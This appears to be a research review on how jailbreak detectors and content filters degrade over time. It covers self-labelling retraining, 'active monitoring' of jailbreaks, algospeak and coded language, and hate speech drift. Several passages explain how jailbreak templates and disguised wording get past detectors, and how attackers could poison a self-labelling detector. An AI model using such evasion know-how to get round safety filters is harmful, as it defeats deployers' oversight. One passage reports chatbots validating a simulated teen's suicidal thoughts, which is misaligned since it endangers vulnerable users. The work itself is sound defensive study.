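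The researchers simulated two kinds of user. Novices pick a template with a probability proportional to its total score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. Experienced users choose based on how fast a template's score is rising. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates, each equally likely to be chosen by a novice or an experienced user, and put a different harmful question into each one.

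A jailbreak detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. That is still a small share, but it is more than 25 times the initial rate.

The detector gradually became less confident about new jailbreaks over several months. The decline was gradual partly because all 3,000 simulated prompts came from only 76 templates, and much of the change was some templates becoming popular while others faded.

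### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Retraining the detector on newer prompts could help, but people would have to label them first. Piet and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the detector's own labels. Each week, the detector classified each new prompt as a jailbreak or benign. The researchers added the prompts to the training data as though those labels were correct, trained a new detector and used it for the following week. The only human labels came from the first month.

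Retraining a jailbreak detector on its own labels can work if each new jailbreak resembles earlier ones. Suppose a new template keeps half the wording of an old one. The detector recognises the old half and labels the whole prompt a jailbreak, so retraining teaches it the new half as well. It may then recognise a later template that shares only the new half. But if a template shares nothing with earlier ones, the detector will probably label it benign, and retraining will reinforce the mistake.

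In the test, self-labelling worked as well as human labelling. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of benign prompts. Over the whole period after training, the detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks. Weekly retraining on its own labels cut that to 0.3%, the same as weekly retraining on correct labels.

The false positive rate matters so much because jailbreaks are rare. If 1,000 of a million prompts were jailbreaks, about 50% of the prompts the retrained detector flagged would be actual jailbreaks. If its false positive rate were 1%, that share would fall to about 9%.

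Self-labelling worked less well when the detector started with only one week of human labels. After retraining, it couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, while a detector retrained on correct labels missed 0.2%. Retraining the self-labelling detector monthly instead of weekly raised its misses to 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% for a detector that was never retrained.

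To save money on training, the researchers tried a version that started from a full month of human labels and retrained only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the unchanged detector's 2.0%. Uncertain prompts are the most likely to contain something new, but the detector is also most likely to label them wrongly.

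### Recognising a jailbreak by what it does

Piet and colleagues built a second system, which they call active monitoring, for jailbreaks that look nothing like earlier ones. It tests what a prompt does instead of comparing its wording with known examples.

The system first checks whether the chatbot's reply was harmful, and ignores the prompt if it wasn't. If it was, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the question inside it. The system then replaces that question with ten known harmful ones in turn, each covering a different kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and sends each version to a small chatbot. If the replies contain at least five of these kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

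Using different kinds of harm helps separate general jailbreaks from prompts that work for only one request. For example, a chatbot given a long violent story might continue it whatever question the system inserts. All ten replies would then contain the same kind of harm, so the system wouldn't count the story as a general jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts and 95.9% of those that produced a harmful reply. The retrained detector caught 99.8% of all attempts at the same false positive rate. Active monitoring did better on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the training data. Among those that produced harmful replies, it caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the detector caught 10% and 14%.

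The two systems would also treat harmless users differently. If someone pastes in a well-known template and asks for a rude poem about their own cooking, a detector that looks only at the prompt may flag the template. Active monitoring would normally not flag the exchange, because the reply is harmless. Piet and colleagues count such cases as missed jailbreaks, but a deployer that only wanted to prevent harm might accept these misses.

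Active monitoring still makes mistakes with harmless prompts. The tool that checked the replies sometimes reacted to words such as "wound" and "abuse", which are common in questions about first aid or surviving violence. The system also sends several extra prompts for each suspicious one, although the first check keeps the total down.

### Drift without a response to the detector

The rise in misses from 0.2% to 5.5% measures how one kind of prompt changed in 2023, but it rests on some strong assumptions. The votes may not reflect which templates people used, since many people use a template without voting on it. The researchers also treated the day each template's score peaked as its first appearance and ignored earlier votes. That leaves out the period when the template was spreading, which is when detecting it matters most.

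The dataset also lacks most of ordinary users' own rewordings, because it covers only general-purpose templates that work in a single message. The researchers used keywords to remove 1,036 role-play prompts that each served one purpose, and removed others by hand. Rephrasing a refused question or explaining the reason for asking would not count as a jailbreak here. Because the researchers put a harmful question into nearly every template that lacked one, the test can't show how the detector would treat curious people who used the same templates harmlessly.

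Piet and colleagues assumed that the correct label for a given prompt never changes, so in this report's terms they studied distribution shift and not concept drift. The assumption is reasonable for a template that tells a chatbot to ignore its rules, but would be less so for a coded term such as "grape".

The researchers also assumed that people neither knew about the detector nor tried to avoid it. This assumption holds because they built the detector after the prompts were written. The detector therefore couldn't affect which prompts arrived, unlike in models of performative prediction. People on JailbreakChat may have abandoned templates that stopped working after OpenAI updated ChatGPT, so the data may reflect some response to OpenAI's changes. The study therefore measures drift, but not how a filter and the people trying to get past it change in response to each other.

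This matters most for self-labelling, which worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep labelling them correctly. If the detector had been blocking prompts, people would have had a reason to look for wordings it missed, and each one they found would have entered the training data labelled "benign".

The more recent *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) also leaves out attackers who watch the detector and switch in response to it. It simulates change by switching between jailbreaks from different sources, some of which its detector has never seen, but the order of the prompts is fixed in advance. It finds that detection gets worse gradually when all the sources are new and the attacker switches faster than the detector can gather the 12 prompts it needs for a decision.

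## How well do detectors read disguised and newly coined language?

The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months missed more prompts as new templates became popular. Social media filters face a similar problem when people respell words or invent new ones, and a different one when an old word takes on a new meaning. How much these changes affect a filter depends partly on what kind it is. In the table, a trained classifier is a smaller program built for one task, while a large language model is trained on a vast amount of general text and gets its instructions in a prompt.

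| Change | Word list | Trained classifier | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling, such as "su1cide" | Misses any spelling that nobody has listed | May miss it, because the word splits into unfamiliar pieces | Usually recognises it |
| New word, such as "unalive" | Misses it until someone adds it | Has only the surrounding words to go on | Knows it if the training data covered it well, and otherwise needs context |
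| Old word with a new meaning, such as "grape" | Misses the new meaning or flags the old one too | Tends to rely on the meaning that was commoner in training | Can separate the meanings if the context is clear |

### What happens to a respelled word

Language models and many classifiers first split text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Suicide" might be a single token, while "su1cide" might become "su", "1" and "cide". The model has learned a lot about the whole word, but those fragments rarely appeared in that order in its training data.

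In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared replacing random characters with deleting whole words. At the same rate of damage, replacing characters changed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words did. They also tested nine models that turn sentences into numbers to compare their meanings. According to the fitted curves, these models kept 85–87% of their original score on a sentence-similarity test when a tenth of the words were deleted, but only 42–57% when a tenth of the characters were replaced.

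Those figures overstate the effect of algospeak. Replacing a tenth of all characters at random alters about 41% of five-letter words. Someone disguising a caption may change only one or two words, and will choose spellings that readers can recognise.

How a model splits text also matters. *TokSuite* (2025) found that models whose vocabularies keep whole words together tended to be more vulnerable to typing errors, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. But large language models often cope well. In *LiteToken* (2026), misspellings reduced the accuracy of two Qwen-3 models by only about 1–2%. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), splitting Chinese text into single characters lowered an older Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test from 77.8 to 74.2.

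A filter may depend on the very word that a writer has disguised, whereas someone answering a question can use the rest of the question to work out what a misspelled word means. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) cites an earlier test in which misspellings and extra punctuation lowered the toxicity scores that Google's Perspective API gave to abusive comments.

Training detectors on disguised words helps. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* introduced software that respells words in five languages, and used its output to train a model to find disguised words. The model scored 0.88 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The software also generated the disguises used for testing, so the model might do worse on spellings that real people invent.

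### New words and old training data

A model can't learn a word from training data that doesn't contain it. To measure how much this matters, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, asked 21 models to define words from a collection of 4,271 recent Korean words. They presented each word both alone and with one sentence in which somebody had used it. They then separated words that appeared before each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, from words that appeared later.

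| Correct definitions | Older words, alone | Older words, with a sentence | Newer words, alone | Newer words, with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 57.5% | 70.0% | 19.5% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8% | 62.2% | 11.2% | 41.8% |
| Average of 13 commercial models | 34.7% | 51.7% | 11.1% | 31.2% |

A word must appear more than a few times in the training data for a model to learn it. In a closer comparison of five models, each could define only 13–30% of the words that first appeared in its own cutoff year. A model could therefore fail to recognize a coded term that was common on TikTok before the model's cutoff. Letting the models search the web narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

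These words were new but not disguised. Some disguises are easier to read because their writers want a wide audience to understand them. Another language model graded the definitions, and a human rater agreed with its grades 81% of the time.

Two tests of new Korean words, Kim and colleagues' and *KoNeoBench* (2026), leave out old words with new meanings because it is hard to establish when a new meaning became common. They therefore don't cover words like "grape", which may be the hardest for a filter.

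### Can current models spot coded language?

Context helps with algospeak too. In 2024, Fillies and Paschke found that GPT-4 could often identify the meaning of an algospeak term when given an example sentence. They took their terms from earlier research, so some may already have been in GPT-4's training data.

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real posts. Two annotators read 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, written between October 2025 and May 2026, and found coded language in 44.8% of them. The researchers deliberately included many posts with likely coded terms, so the share in an ordinary feed would be lower.

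GPT-5.4 correctly identified whether a post contained coded language 78.5% of the time. When the prompt also described 11 ways of disguising meaning, its accuracy rose to 84.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 reached 83.2% and 82.8% with the same descriptions. Two older types of trained classifier were about 68% accurate. The comparison is a little unfair to the classifiers, because the researchers tested them on posts collected with search terms absent from their training data, while the language models may have been trained on some of the coded terms.

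Accuracy also depended on the type of disguise. Without the descriptions, GPT-5.4 detected 80% of the posts with altered spellings, 65% of those with sound-alikes and 56% of those that used an existing word or symbol with a new meaning. The descriptions raised these figures to 94%, 76% and 71%.

Finding the coded words themselves was harder. Even with the descriptions, GPT-5.4 found only 62% of them, and 29% of the expressions it marked were mistakes. It did worse still on 800 Chinese reviews, judging 70% correctly with the descriptions and 58% without. Answering "not coded" every time would have scored 51%. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested slightly older models on Chinese reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision.

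### How much disguise does it take?

Fillies and colleagues tested the trade-off between readability and detection by altering sentences step by step. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long, and checked that GPT-4o classified them as misinformation. GPT-4o then picked out the six words in each statement that mattered most to the classification. A researcher altered these words in order of importance, making five versions of each statement, the last with about half the sentence changed. Using seven kinds of disguise produced 700 altered statements.

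Seven language models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, then attempted two tasks. The detection task was to judge whether each statement was misinformation, and the understanding task was to restore the original words.

The researchers summarised the results with logistic curves, which are S-shaped. For detection, the curve can be written as

*C*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *d*₀)))

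*C*(*d*) is the share of statements the model still catches after *d* alterations, *d*₀ is the number of alterations at which it misses half, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. When GPT-4o-mini read statements with code words, *d*₀ was 2.71 and *k* was 1.48, so the curve predicts that the model would catch 74% of statements with two code words and 13% with four. Paraphrases disguised statements less well. Their *d*₀ was 4.43 and their *k* was 0.82, so the curve predicts that the model would catch 88% of statements with two paraphrased words and 59% with four.

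The paper's appendix gives a *d*₀ of 3.7 for code words instead of 2.7, but the lower figure fits better with the researchers' report that 80% of statements got past GPT-4o-mini at the fourth level. By the appendix's figures, code words were still the most effective disguise against all seven models, and 1.7 of them were enough to get half the statements past Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Respelling was much less effective. Even at the highest level of alteration, GPT-4o-mini caught over 80% of the statements in which the researcher had replaced letters with numbers or symbols. Fillies and colleagues think this is because substitutions such as "@" for "a" are so common that the models have learned them.

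They call the point at which most readers can no longer follow most of a message the Majority Understandable Modulation, or MUM. Someone who wants to reach many people without being caught would choose the amount of disguise *d* that maximises

*U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*))

where *U* is the share of readers who understand the message and *D* is the chance that the filter catches it. Fillies and colleagues expect the best choice to lie just below the MUM. (They also use "MUM" for the point at which most models stop detecting the misinformation, so a figure such as 2.7 code words says nothing about whether people could still read the statement.)

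The table compares the two thresholds for GPT-4o-mini.

| Disguise | Alterations before detection fell below half | Alterations before understanding fell below half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelling as another known word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrases | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Sound-alikes | Not within five | Not within five |
| Respelling as a non-word | Not within five | Not within five |

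Taken literally, these results mean that it is hard to evade a filter and still be understood. Code words lost their meaning well before they fooled the detector. Non-word respellings and sound-alikes stayed readable, but the detector still recognized them. Only respelling a word as another known word kept it readable for longer than it stayed detectable, and the difference was small.

However, the figures for understanding are weak evidence about people, because they come from tests of language models, not human readers. The models also had to restore the original words almost exactly, which is harder than understanding the message, since someone can understand a good paraphrase without guessing which word it replaced.

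The code words also differed from real ones because a researcher had just invented them. "Grape" works because many readers already know what it means. In Fillies and colleagues' theory, shared knowledge lets people tolerate more disguise, but they didn't test this. People might still understand a well-known coded term at a level of disguise that would make an invented one unreadable, though a recent model might know the term too.

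For harmless users, the most important gap in the test is that all 20 original statements were misinformation, so a model that labelled every odd-looking sentence as misinformation would have scored perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still caught most statements after emoji had replaced so many words that it could no longer restore most of them. It may have recognised the claim from the remaining words, or it may have treated the emoji as suspicious, in which case it would also flag harmless posts that used them.

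### Do detectors keep up from year to year?

Ali and colleagues tested an older hate speech classifier on newer social media posts and found that its accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. The drop might reflect changes in language, but the newer posts may also have differed in other ways.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in two experiments, from small open models to GPT-4o and commercial moderation tools. The experiment on yearly change used English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, drawn from a Singaporean dataset. GPT-4o did best overall, with an F1 of 0.71 averaged across years and the hateful and harmless labels. Its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its F1 for harmless posts barely changed. Most models became worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones.

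Much of the decline probably occurred because hateful posts made up a smaller share of the later sample. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labelled everything harmless, its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. A smaller share reduces precision, so even with its 2017 error rates, GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts would have fallen to about 0.64 by 2022. Changes in language could still explain some of the remaining drop to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models relied on older meanings. "Gammon", for example, is a kind of ham, but the word became a political insult in Britain.

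The experiment on new words avoids this problem because it compares pairs of sentences. In each of 341 pairs, one sentence contained an ordinary word and the other a new word from 2020–2023 with the same meaning, so both deserved the same label. GPT-4o gave the two sentences different labels in 9.4% of pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. Perspective API did so in only 2.9% and also had the highest F1, at 0.71. Some models had a rate of zero because they gave every sentence the same label, so a low rate isn't necessarily a good sign.

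Blends and other words built from existing parts, such as "doomscrolling", changed the models' verdicts most often on average. These results don't show how often a new word would hide hate speech, because verdicts could change in either direction and people hadn't coined most of these words to avoid filters.

Developers usually compare detectors on fixed sets of test posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues checked whether the models that ranked highest on four such benchmarks also did well in their two experiments. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and one of about 0 would mean they were unrelated. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and seven were negative. These results suggest that benchmark scores are unreliable for choosing a filter that will last, but they don't show that high scores predict poor performance over time, because every 90% confidence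 interval included zero. Even the fixed benchmarks agreed with one another only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.36.

Training on a wider range of years may help. *ParsHate* (2026) tested detectors on Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 and found that those trained on all ten years performed more consistently than those trained on recent posts, which did poorly on earlier ones.

### When an old word turns hateful

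Some words acquire a hateful meaning without losing their harmless one. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for such words in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. They started with more than 21,000 entries from existing lists of abusive words and kept those that had both harmless and derogatory definitions and appeared in both periods. After further filtering, they used two of Google's Gemini 3 models to assess the remaining words by early 20th-century and modern standards. They then manually checked the words whose assessment changed and kept 19, including "snowflake", "curry", "tart" and "ratchet".

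A word list can't handle ordinary words that double as insults well. A filter that lists "curry" will flag recipes, and one that doesn't will miss the insult. Ali and colleagues found "India" on a widely used list of hateful terms, although almost everyone who writes it means the country. A classifier can do better, but only if its training data contains enough examples of both meanings.

The 19 words Franzese and colleagues studied don't show how often or how quickly words turn hateful. They had chosen five of the words in advance to check that their method worked. Individual runs of the two Gemini models agreed on only about 5% of words, so the team combined ten runs of each. All 19 words changed from harmless to hateful, probably because newspapers rarely printed slurs, while most of the modern posts came from extremist forums. The team also didn't test any detectors on the words.

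### From meaning to harm

Decoding a term correctly does not establish whether a post breaks the rules. If a filter converts "unalive" to "suicide" and then flags every post containing "suicide", it flags a support group's posts along with the harmful ones, just as it would if "unalive" were on its word list.

Researchers increasingly treat decoding disguised language and recognizing toxicity as separate tasks. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) tests whether a model can undo the disguise in a harmless text and, separately, whether it can tell that a disguised text is toxic. Firoozfar and colleagues warn against automatically removing posts for containing coded language, because vulnerable people use the same disguises to protect themselves.

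Judging harm can be difficult even when nobody has disguised anything. Some communities use slurs aimed at them as terms of pride or friendship, which linguists call reclaiming a slur. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems based on language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three well-known slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. No system reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Four of the systems were built for moderation, but whether a system was built for that purpose explained little about how well it did.

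Extra information in the prompt helped models less with judging reclaimed and derogatory uses of words than with decoding hidden meanings. *IYKYK* (2025) describes earlier research in which a language model decoded antisemitic dog whistles better when the prompt included cues such as a definition of a dog whistle. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions.

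Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers compared the systems. When Llama Guard 3, one of the moderation systems, marked a post as unsafe, they counted the post as labeled "derogatory", even though the system might have flagged it for another reason. The human annotators also had an advantage, because the researchers instructed them to assume that the writer belonged to the community in question. A filter often can't reliably determine this, and whether a sentence is friendly or abusive can depend on who wrote it.

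## Does benign evasion make harmful content harder to find?

When harmless users disguise a word, they change how well each word separates harmful posts from harmless ones, but not the number of harmful posts.

Benign evasion could make harmful posts harder to find in four ways. A coded term that once suggested bad intent may stop doing so when everyone uses it. People with harmful aims may adopt codes that harmless users have made familiar. A filter that blocks the new codes may flag innocent uses, which takes up moderators' time. A classifier may still rely on labels people assigned before the codes became popular.

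But harmful users also disguise their words for their own reasons, and people pick up new words for fun. So evidence that coded words hide harmful posts is not enough to blame harmless users.

### One plain word and its code

Suppose a plain word appears in 5,000 harmful posts and 45,000 harmless ones, and a code word for it appears in 500 harmful posts and 500 harmless ones. A filter that flags the plain word has a precision of 10%, and one that flags the code word has a precision of 50%. Then the writers of 36,000 of the harmless posts switch from the plain word to the code word. The first filter's precision rises to 36%, because only 9,000 harmless posts still contain the plain word. The second filter's precision falls to 1.4%, because only 500 of the 37,000 posts that now contain the code word are harmful.

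Now suppose the writers of 4,000 harmful posts also switch away from the plain word. A filter that flags only that word returns to 10% precision, but it catches 1,000 of the 5,500 harmful posts instead of 5,000. A deployer that reviews only flagged posts would find the same share of them harmful as before anyone switched. It would also see flags fall from 50,000 to 10,000, and might mistake the drop for an improvement.

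The harmless users didn't cause those 4,000 misses, because the filter would have missed just as many if only the harmful posts had used the code. Harmless users make a difference once the deployer learns about the code. In the table's last column, moderators know both terms and have time to read 10,000 posts. They start with the term that has the higher precision and pick posts at random.

| Who switches to the code | Precision of the plain word | Precision of the code | Harmful posts that still use the plain word | Harmful posts found in 10,000 reviews |
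|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 50% | 5,000 | 1,400 |
| 36,000 harmless posts | 36% | 1.4% | 5,000 | 3,570 |
| 4,000 harmful posts | 2.2% | 90% | 1,000 | 4,610 |
| Both | 10% | 11% | 1,000 | 1,100 |

If harmful posts have not moved to the code, benign evasion helps moderators find 3,570 of them instead of 1,400. If they have moved, moderators find 1,100 instead of 4,610, because the code would have identified the harmful posts if benign users had not also used it. The effect therefore depends on whether harmful users adopt the same code, and on whether they would have done so even if benign users had not.

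Ordinary language change can lower the code's precision without affecting the plain word's. Suppose another 20,000 posts use the code as a joke, and their writers would never have used the plain word. The code's precision falls from 11% to 7%, while the plain word's stays at 10%.

All of this assumes that the word is the filter's only clue. A language model can also use the rest of the post, so the effect on a modern filter is probably smaller. That context helps less when a video's text is only a few words and a hashtag.

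### Do common words hide harmful videos?

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* has some of the clearest figures on coded terms in harmful posts. The researchers set up simulated teenage accounts on Douyin and Kwai and collected the videos the apps recommended. They labelled 1,755 potentially harmful videos by hand and found that at least 11.05% of them, or about 194, contained one or more of 13 coded terms. Many of the terms are everyday words. "Roller skating" meant riding a bike on its back wheel, and "correction fluid" meant e-cigarettes made to look like correction fluid bottles.

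Terms like these hide harmful videos among harmless ones, since a filter that flagged "roller skating" would probably find mostly videos of people skating. But the phrase was common long before anyone used it to avoid a filter, so the people who posted the harmful videos could have hidden them this way even if no harmless user had ever disguised a word.

The 11.05% figure also can't show how strongly the terms indicate harm, because it covers only harmful videos. The researchers labelled 1,755 harmless videos too, and counting the same terms in those would be a first step towards measuring this. The harmful sample came partly from accounts that the researchers had steered with recurring keywords, which may have brought in more coded terms than usual. At least one of the 13 terms, "betel nut", is hardly a code, since it is the name of the product.

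More than twice as many of the harmful videos (23.36%) used other tricks, such as covering a face or a cigarette with visual effects, adding large numbers of emoji, or including reassuring slogans. These tricks don't require vocabulary that harmless users have made popular.

According to the paper, disguised videos were more likely than undisguised ones to stay up for their first month, but its table of survival rates combines the two. On Kwai, 95.9% of the videos found in December 2025 were still up a month later, so disguise can't have made much difference there. Some of the videos that stayed up may also have been harmless. In a check on 1,000 videos from live feeds, the researchers' classifier wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. It flagged 6.1% of the videos in the main collection, so at that error rate, more than half of the flagged videos would have been harmless, and the apps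 would have had no reason to remove them.

### Who uses the disguised hashtags?

Eating-disorder hashtags on TikTok are a better test, because people in recovery and people who promote the illness both have reason to disguise them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024) mapped which of 612 popular hashtags appeared together in 14,816 posts from 2016 to 2023. They identified ten that people seemed to use to get past moderation, such as #edrecocery, and all ten belonged to the cluster about recovery.

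The researchers then watched videos with these tags. Videos with the five most common disguised tags often gave advice on recovery or described the harm the illness had done. Many videos under another tag, an abbreviation, glorified eating disorders. People in recovery had good reason to misspell their tags, because TikTok had blocked searches for the correctly spelled #edrecovery.

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring both groups on one platform. But it doesn't count the helpful and harmful videos under each tag or show which group used a tag first. It also offers some evidence against the idea that harmful users borrow tags from harmless ones. If they readily took up tags that harmless users had made popular, the five most common tags should have contained many harmful videos.

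Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, analysed what appears to be the same TikTok collection. They found that posts with disguised tags scored higher on an automated measure of toxicity than posts with ordinary tags. These scores don't show that disguised tags attract harmful users, because the tool measures things like insults and obscenity, not whether a post promotes an eating disorder. People often swear when they describe their own suffering. On Twitter, the tool also gave high scores to people criticising pro-anorexia accounts.

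Lerman and colleagues found people promoting anorexia under undisguised tags such as #thinspo on Twitter, which had moderated the subject loosely. This fits the earlier comparison of Instagram and Twitter by Stewart and colleagues. Harmful users seem to disguise their tags mainly because a filter would otherwise block them, regardless of what harmless users do.

Harmful and harmless posts about self-harm are more thoroughly mixed. *Digital mental health and hidden support* (Martínez-Pastor, Blanco-Ruiz and Feijóo, 2025) analysed 400 TikTok posts about self-injury from early 2024, many of which used the community's shared euphemisms. Some presented self-injury as a way of coping and others gently encouraged recovery, but few openly discouraged self-injury. None of the posts carried a warning from TikTok, and 97.5% of the accounts were still active. The researchers suggest that coded language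 may explain the missing warnings, but the sample can't show that coded posts escaped warnings more often than plain ones, because no post had one.

The TikTok videos that Grant-Allen and colleagues studied were similarly mixed. One creator discouraging self-harm listed "accidental unalive" among its dangers. The videos that glamorised self-harm often relied on pictures of objects with a hidden meaning, a method that does not depend on harmless users' spellings.

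These studies show that helpful and harmful posts share codes. It is plausible that harmful users got the codes from harmless ones, but the studies don't show this. Fillies and colleagues distinguish algospeak, which communities develop and which depends on shared context, from text altered purely to fool a classifier. A person who wants to spread harmful material widely needs an audience that can read the code, and harmless users have already taught millions of people to read "unalive".

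### False alarms and old labels

"Ana" is short for anorexia in some online communities, but it is also a common first name in Spanish and Portuguese. Bickham and colleagues found that TikTok had blocked searches for #ana and sent people to mental health resources instead. TikTok had also blocked #anoreksja, which the researchers classed as one of ten disguised tags, although it is the Polish word for anorexia. That block would have stopped Polish speakers looking for ordinary information as well as people looking for encouragement to starve.

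Martínez-Pastor and colleagues found similar ambiguity when they searched for nine hashtags that earlier research had linked to self-injury, including #scars. The search returned 875 posts, but only 102 met the criteria for their study. The 773 excluded posts included duplicates and posts in languages the researchers didn't understand, so not all were unrelated to self-injury. Still, a filter that flagged every post with these tags would probably flag many posts about something else.

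In most of these cases, as with #3D, the term already had an innocent meaning. Benign evasion adds a different kind of false alarm, in which the code has its sensitive meaning but the post is harmless. A filter that blocked #edrecocery would mostly affect people talking about eating disorders, many of them trying to recover. These false alarms can indirectly make harmful posts harder to find if they take up reviewers' time or cause so many complaints that the deployer drops the rule.

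Old labels can cause false alarms too. For *Stronger Together*, Wong (2025) trained a hate speech detector on about 25,000 tweets from a dataset published in 2017 and compiled by searching for terms from a list. The detector was 90% accurate on labelled tweets of the same kind. But on New Zealand tweets from 2018 to 2023, it marked words such as "bugger", "digger" and "staggering" as hate speech, apparently because they share strings of letters with slurs.

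Wong argues that labels based on slurs become redundant once platforms have moderated the slurs away. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the training tweets weren't chosen to represent New Zealand English, in which "bugger" is a mild, everyday swear word, and only 1,430 were hate speech. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone had disguised anything.

The worked example shows how benign evasion could have a similar effect. Before harmless users arrived, half of the posts with the code were harmful, so a classifier trained on them would treat the code as strong evidence of harm. After they arrived, only 1.4% were harmful, so the same classifier would give the code far too much weight. The old labels are still correct, because the posts haven't changed. This is distribution shift for a classifier that reads whole posts, but it looks like concept drift for a filter that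 checks only the word, because the chance that a post with the code is harmful has fallen.

Labels also go out of date even when no harmless user is evading filters. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* describes how images of Korean pop stars became common in such videos in the 2020s, so a dataset from a few years earlier would contain few of them. According to the paper, research on this material can take more than one or two years to publish, and the references may have changed again by then.

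### Could benign evasion make harmful posts easier to find?

In the worked example, moderators find more than twice as many harmful posts when only harmless users stop using the plain word. This result depends on many harmful users continuing to use it. Some probably would, since not everyone who breaks the rules plans carefully. In the Chinese videos, the 13 coded terms appeared in only about a ninth of the harmful videos sampled, although the researchers call this a minimum and other videos used different disguises.

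Popularity also makes a code easier to learn. Once millions of people use a word, journalists explain it, dictionaries list it, and it appears in training data often enough for a language model to learn its meaning. Moderators may never see a code that only fifty people share. If harmful users adopt a popular code instead of inventing a private one, the deployer at least knows which word to check for.

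But a code that everybody understands is no use to harmful users who want secrecy. Firoozfar and colleagues note that people can replace codewords once others start to recognise them. A popular code might therefore attract people who want a large audience and drive away those who want to stay hidden.

Learning a popular code may not help moderators much, either. In the table's last row, they know the code but still find only 1,100 harmful posts in 10,000 reviews.

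### What if someone in danger uses the code?

Platforms also use filters to find people who need help. Benign evasion can make these filters miss someone even when no harmful user has adopted the coded language. Someone at risk of suicide may write "unalive" out of habit, or because they fear the platform will remove the post, and a system that would have offered support may miss them.

Many platforms offer that support when someone searches for particular words. Haime and Biddle (2025), in *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms*, searched Instagram, TikTok and Tumblr for plain and coded terms. Plain searches about suicide and self-harm returned no posts on any of the three platforms, only helplines or advice. Coded searches returned posts, including more graphic and harmful ones, and revealed further coded hashtags. The researchers left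 the codes out of their paper to avoid publicising them.

Haime and Biddle warn that people who use codes may miss genuine information and support. They don't explicitly say that coded searches showed no help messages, and platforms recognise some codes, as TikTok did with "sewer slide". On Tellmi, a small British mental health app, a coded search returned only harmless discussion because human moderators check everything before it appears.

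A chatbot's safety system could make the same mistake if it checked only for listed words such as "suicide". A current language model can probably interpret "unalive", but it can still mishandle suicidal thoughts expressed indirectly. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts talked to four chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in her first message. Gemini 3.1 Pro later called her wish to escape a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions without mentioning a helpline. Grok 4.3 gave her crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts. These examples come from a single run and involve indirect wording, not coded words, so they don't show how the chatbots would respond to "unalive".

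Deployers also have reason not to react to every hint. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) includes instructions for a classifier that looks for suicidal thoughts in conversations. The instructions warn that many people who say they can't go on want a situation to end, not their life, and tell the classifier not to flag someone for ambiguous language alone.

Jokes could make that ambiguity worse. Suppose people post 1,000 messages a day about wanting to "unalive" themselves, and 100 are serious. If jokes raise the total to 10,000, the serious share falls from 10% to 1%. A system that responds only when a message is likely enough to be serious may then stop reacting to the phrase and miss those 100 messages, even though "unalive" is on its list.

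This too is an inference, as none of these studies documents a crisis system that missed someone because they wrote "unalive". Deployers can also accept many more false alarms from a crisis system than from one that removes posts, because showing a helpline to someone who was joking does little harm.

### How could researchers test the causal claim?

None of these studies follows harmless and harmful users of the same code over time, so the claim that harmless users' evasion makes harmful posts harder to find is an inference from separate pieces of evidence.

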